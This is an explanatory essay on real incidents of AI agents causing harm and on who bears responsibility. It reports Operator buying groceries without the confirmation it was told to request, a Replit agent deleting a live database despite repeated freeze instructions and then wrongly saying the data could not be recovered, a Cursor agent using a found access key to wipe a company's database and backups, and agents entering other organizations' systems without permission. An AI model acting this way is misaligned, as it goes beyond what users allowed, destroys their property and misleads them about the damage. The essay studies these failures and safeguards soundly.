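An agent might do a million jobs a day, send one email per job, and get the recipient wrong 0.1% of the time. If its developer takes five days to find and fix the fault, 5,000 emails will go to the wrong person. Some problems take much longer to find. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' live systems without permission, and that one incident went undetected for months.

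### An unauthorized grocery order

In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it logins for grocery services, and with them access to the payment cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it switched to Instacart. It bought eggs there without asking, for a total of $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

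OpenAI had anticipated this kind of mistake. Its *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the product's safeguards. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) quotes a copy of the agent's instructions, which require it to ask before submitting a purchase.

In its tests before launch, OpenAI had also found that Operator made serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, in about 5% of tasks. Asking users to confirm actions reduced that rate by about 90%, to about one task in 200. If 10,000 people had each given Operator one such task a day, it would still have made about 50 serious errors daily. OpenAI's tests had predicted failures like Fowler's, and the company released Operator with that risk remaining.

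A more useful test would have checked whether Operator could pay without the user's consent. Operator could, because the safeguard relied on the model to request confirmation. Code that withheld the saved card until the user clicked would have been more reliable, though it is harder to build for the whole web than for a single shop. Monitoring could have helped only if it had stopped the order before Operator submitted it.

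OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. OpenAI later replaced the model with one that had extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, also requires approval at checkout. These changes should make unauthorized purchases rarer, but some risk remains to the extent that they rely on a model's judgment.

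### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says it had told the agent to stop making changes, including in eleven warnings in capitals. The agent said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it, according to Fortune (2025).

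Checking what the agent could access would have revealed this danger. Test data and live data were in the same database, which SaaStr had not realized. A tester could have discovered this in minutes by adding a fake customer to the test version and looking for it in the live app. Another set of programming tasks might not have revealed the danger, since the agent had already worked on the app for more than 100 hours.

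Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and giving the agent access to instructions for using them. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze on changes. Separating the databases is the most convincing change because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

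A similar accident happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The backups turned out not to be lost, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains the accident from Railway's point of view.

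Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access key on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered keys with narrower access, but Abdelwahab admits that the company's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

PocketOS could have found the danger by searching the computer for stored keys, as in the third step of the safety case above. Railway could have found another fault by deleting one test database from its website and another through a command sent directly by a program. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the website, but not one made by direct command. Neither test requires thousands of runs or a prediction of why an agent might delete a database.

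Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to backups. This would have made the PocketOS accident much easier to repair. But the delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the delay has expired.

Replit and Cursor offer their agents for programming, but the tools that caused the damage are not specific to programming. A household assistant with a command line and a stored password could make the same kind of mistake.

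The two accidents also show that reporting an accident prevents another one elsewhere only if other companies check their own products for the same fault. Replit's repair protected its own customers, but Railway's customers were still exposed to a similar fault nine months after the first accident made the news.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such accidents. Like the catalogs of failures described earlier, this collection can help testers but gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many jobs agents did or how many accidents went unreported.

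### What developers disclose

A company deciding whether to approve an agent may have little published evidence. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents that could handle general tasks. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

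Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%) were blank. The share was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their work, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Perplexity's browser agent Comet had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for it.

A developer with a blank entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies replied in any detail. Their cutoff was the end of 2025, so the figures may also be out of date. Even so, private tests are little help to customers who cannot see the results.

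Many developers publish certificates for security standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are evidence that a company has certain controls for protecting information, not that its agent completes jobs correctly. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, had certificates and an outside security test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the test.

The US standards agency NIST asks for evidence closer to actual use. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, advises organizations to document a system's intended purposes and setting, measure its performance in similar conditions, monitor it after release and keep a way to override it or shut it down. The framework sets no pass mark for agents. An accounting firm could follow all of this advice for the receipts agent, but the developer of a generalist agent would have trouble documenting its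 intended purposes and setting.

A way to shut an agent down should be easier to provide, since it does not depend on the agent's purpose. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop control.

### Developer or deployer?

One position is that the developer is mainly responsible, because it chose to sell an open-ended product, controls the default settings and has the best information about the agent's failures. OpenAI, for example, already knew Operator's error rate when Fowler asked it for eggs. A developer can also spread the cost of a large test over millions of users, none of whom could reasonably pay for it alone.

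The other position gives more responsibility to the deployer, the organization that uses the agent. The deployer knows which jobs the agent will do, which files it can reach and how serious a mistake would be. A developer could test the agent thoroughly on bookkeeping and still not know how it would handle one firm's unusual spreadsheet.

Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as joint products of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see or control the other's part. The PocketOS deletion involved at least four companies: Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway ran the database, and PocketOS had a powerful key on a computer the agent could search. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" by AI and digital service providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*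 (2026). Railway's account supports part of that complaint, but narrower access would have prevented the deletion whichever company was most at fault.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A company that deploys an agent should therefore not expect to avoid responsibility to its customers by blaming the software. The tribunal did not decide whether such a company can recover the money from the software's developer.

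It makes sense to assign each test to whoever can run it. A developer can test whether its agent asks before paying, and can set it up with limited access. A business can try the agent on its own work and check which passwords it can access. Someone using an agent to buy eggs can do very little of this, and the AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. The case for holding the developer responsible is therefore strongest for household assistants, even though their developers know the least about what users will ask the assistants to do.
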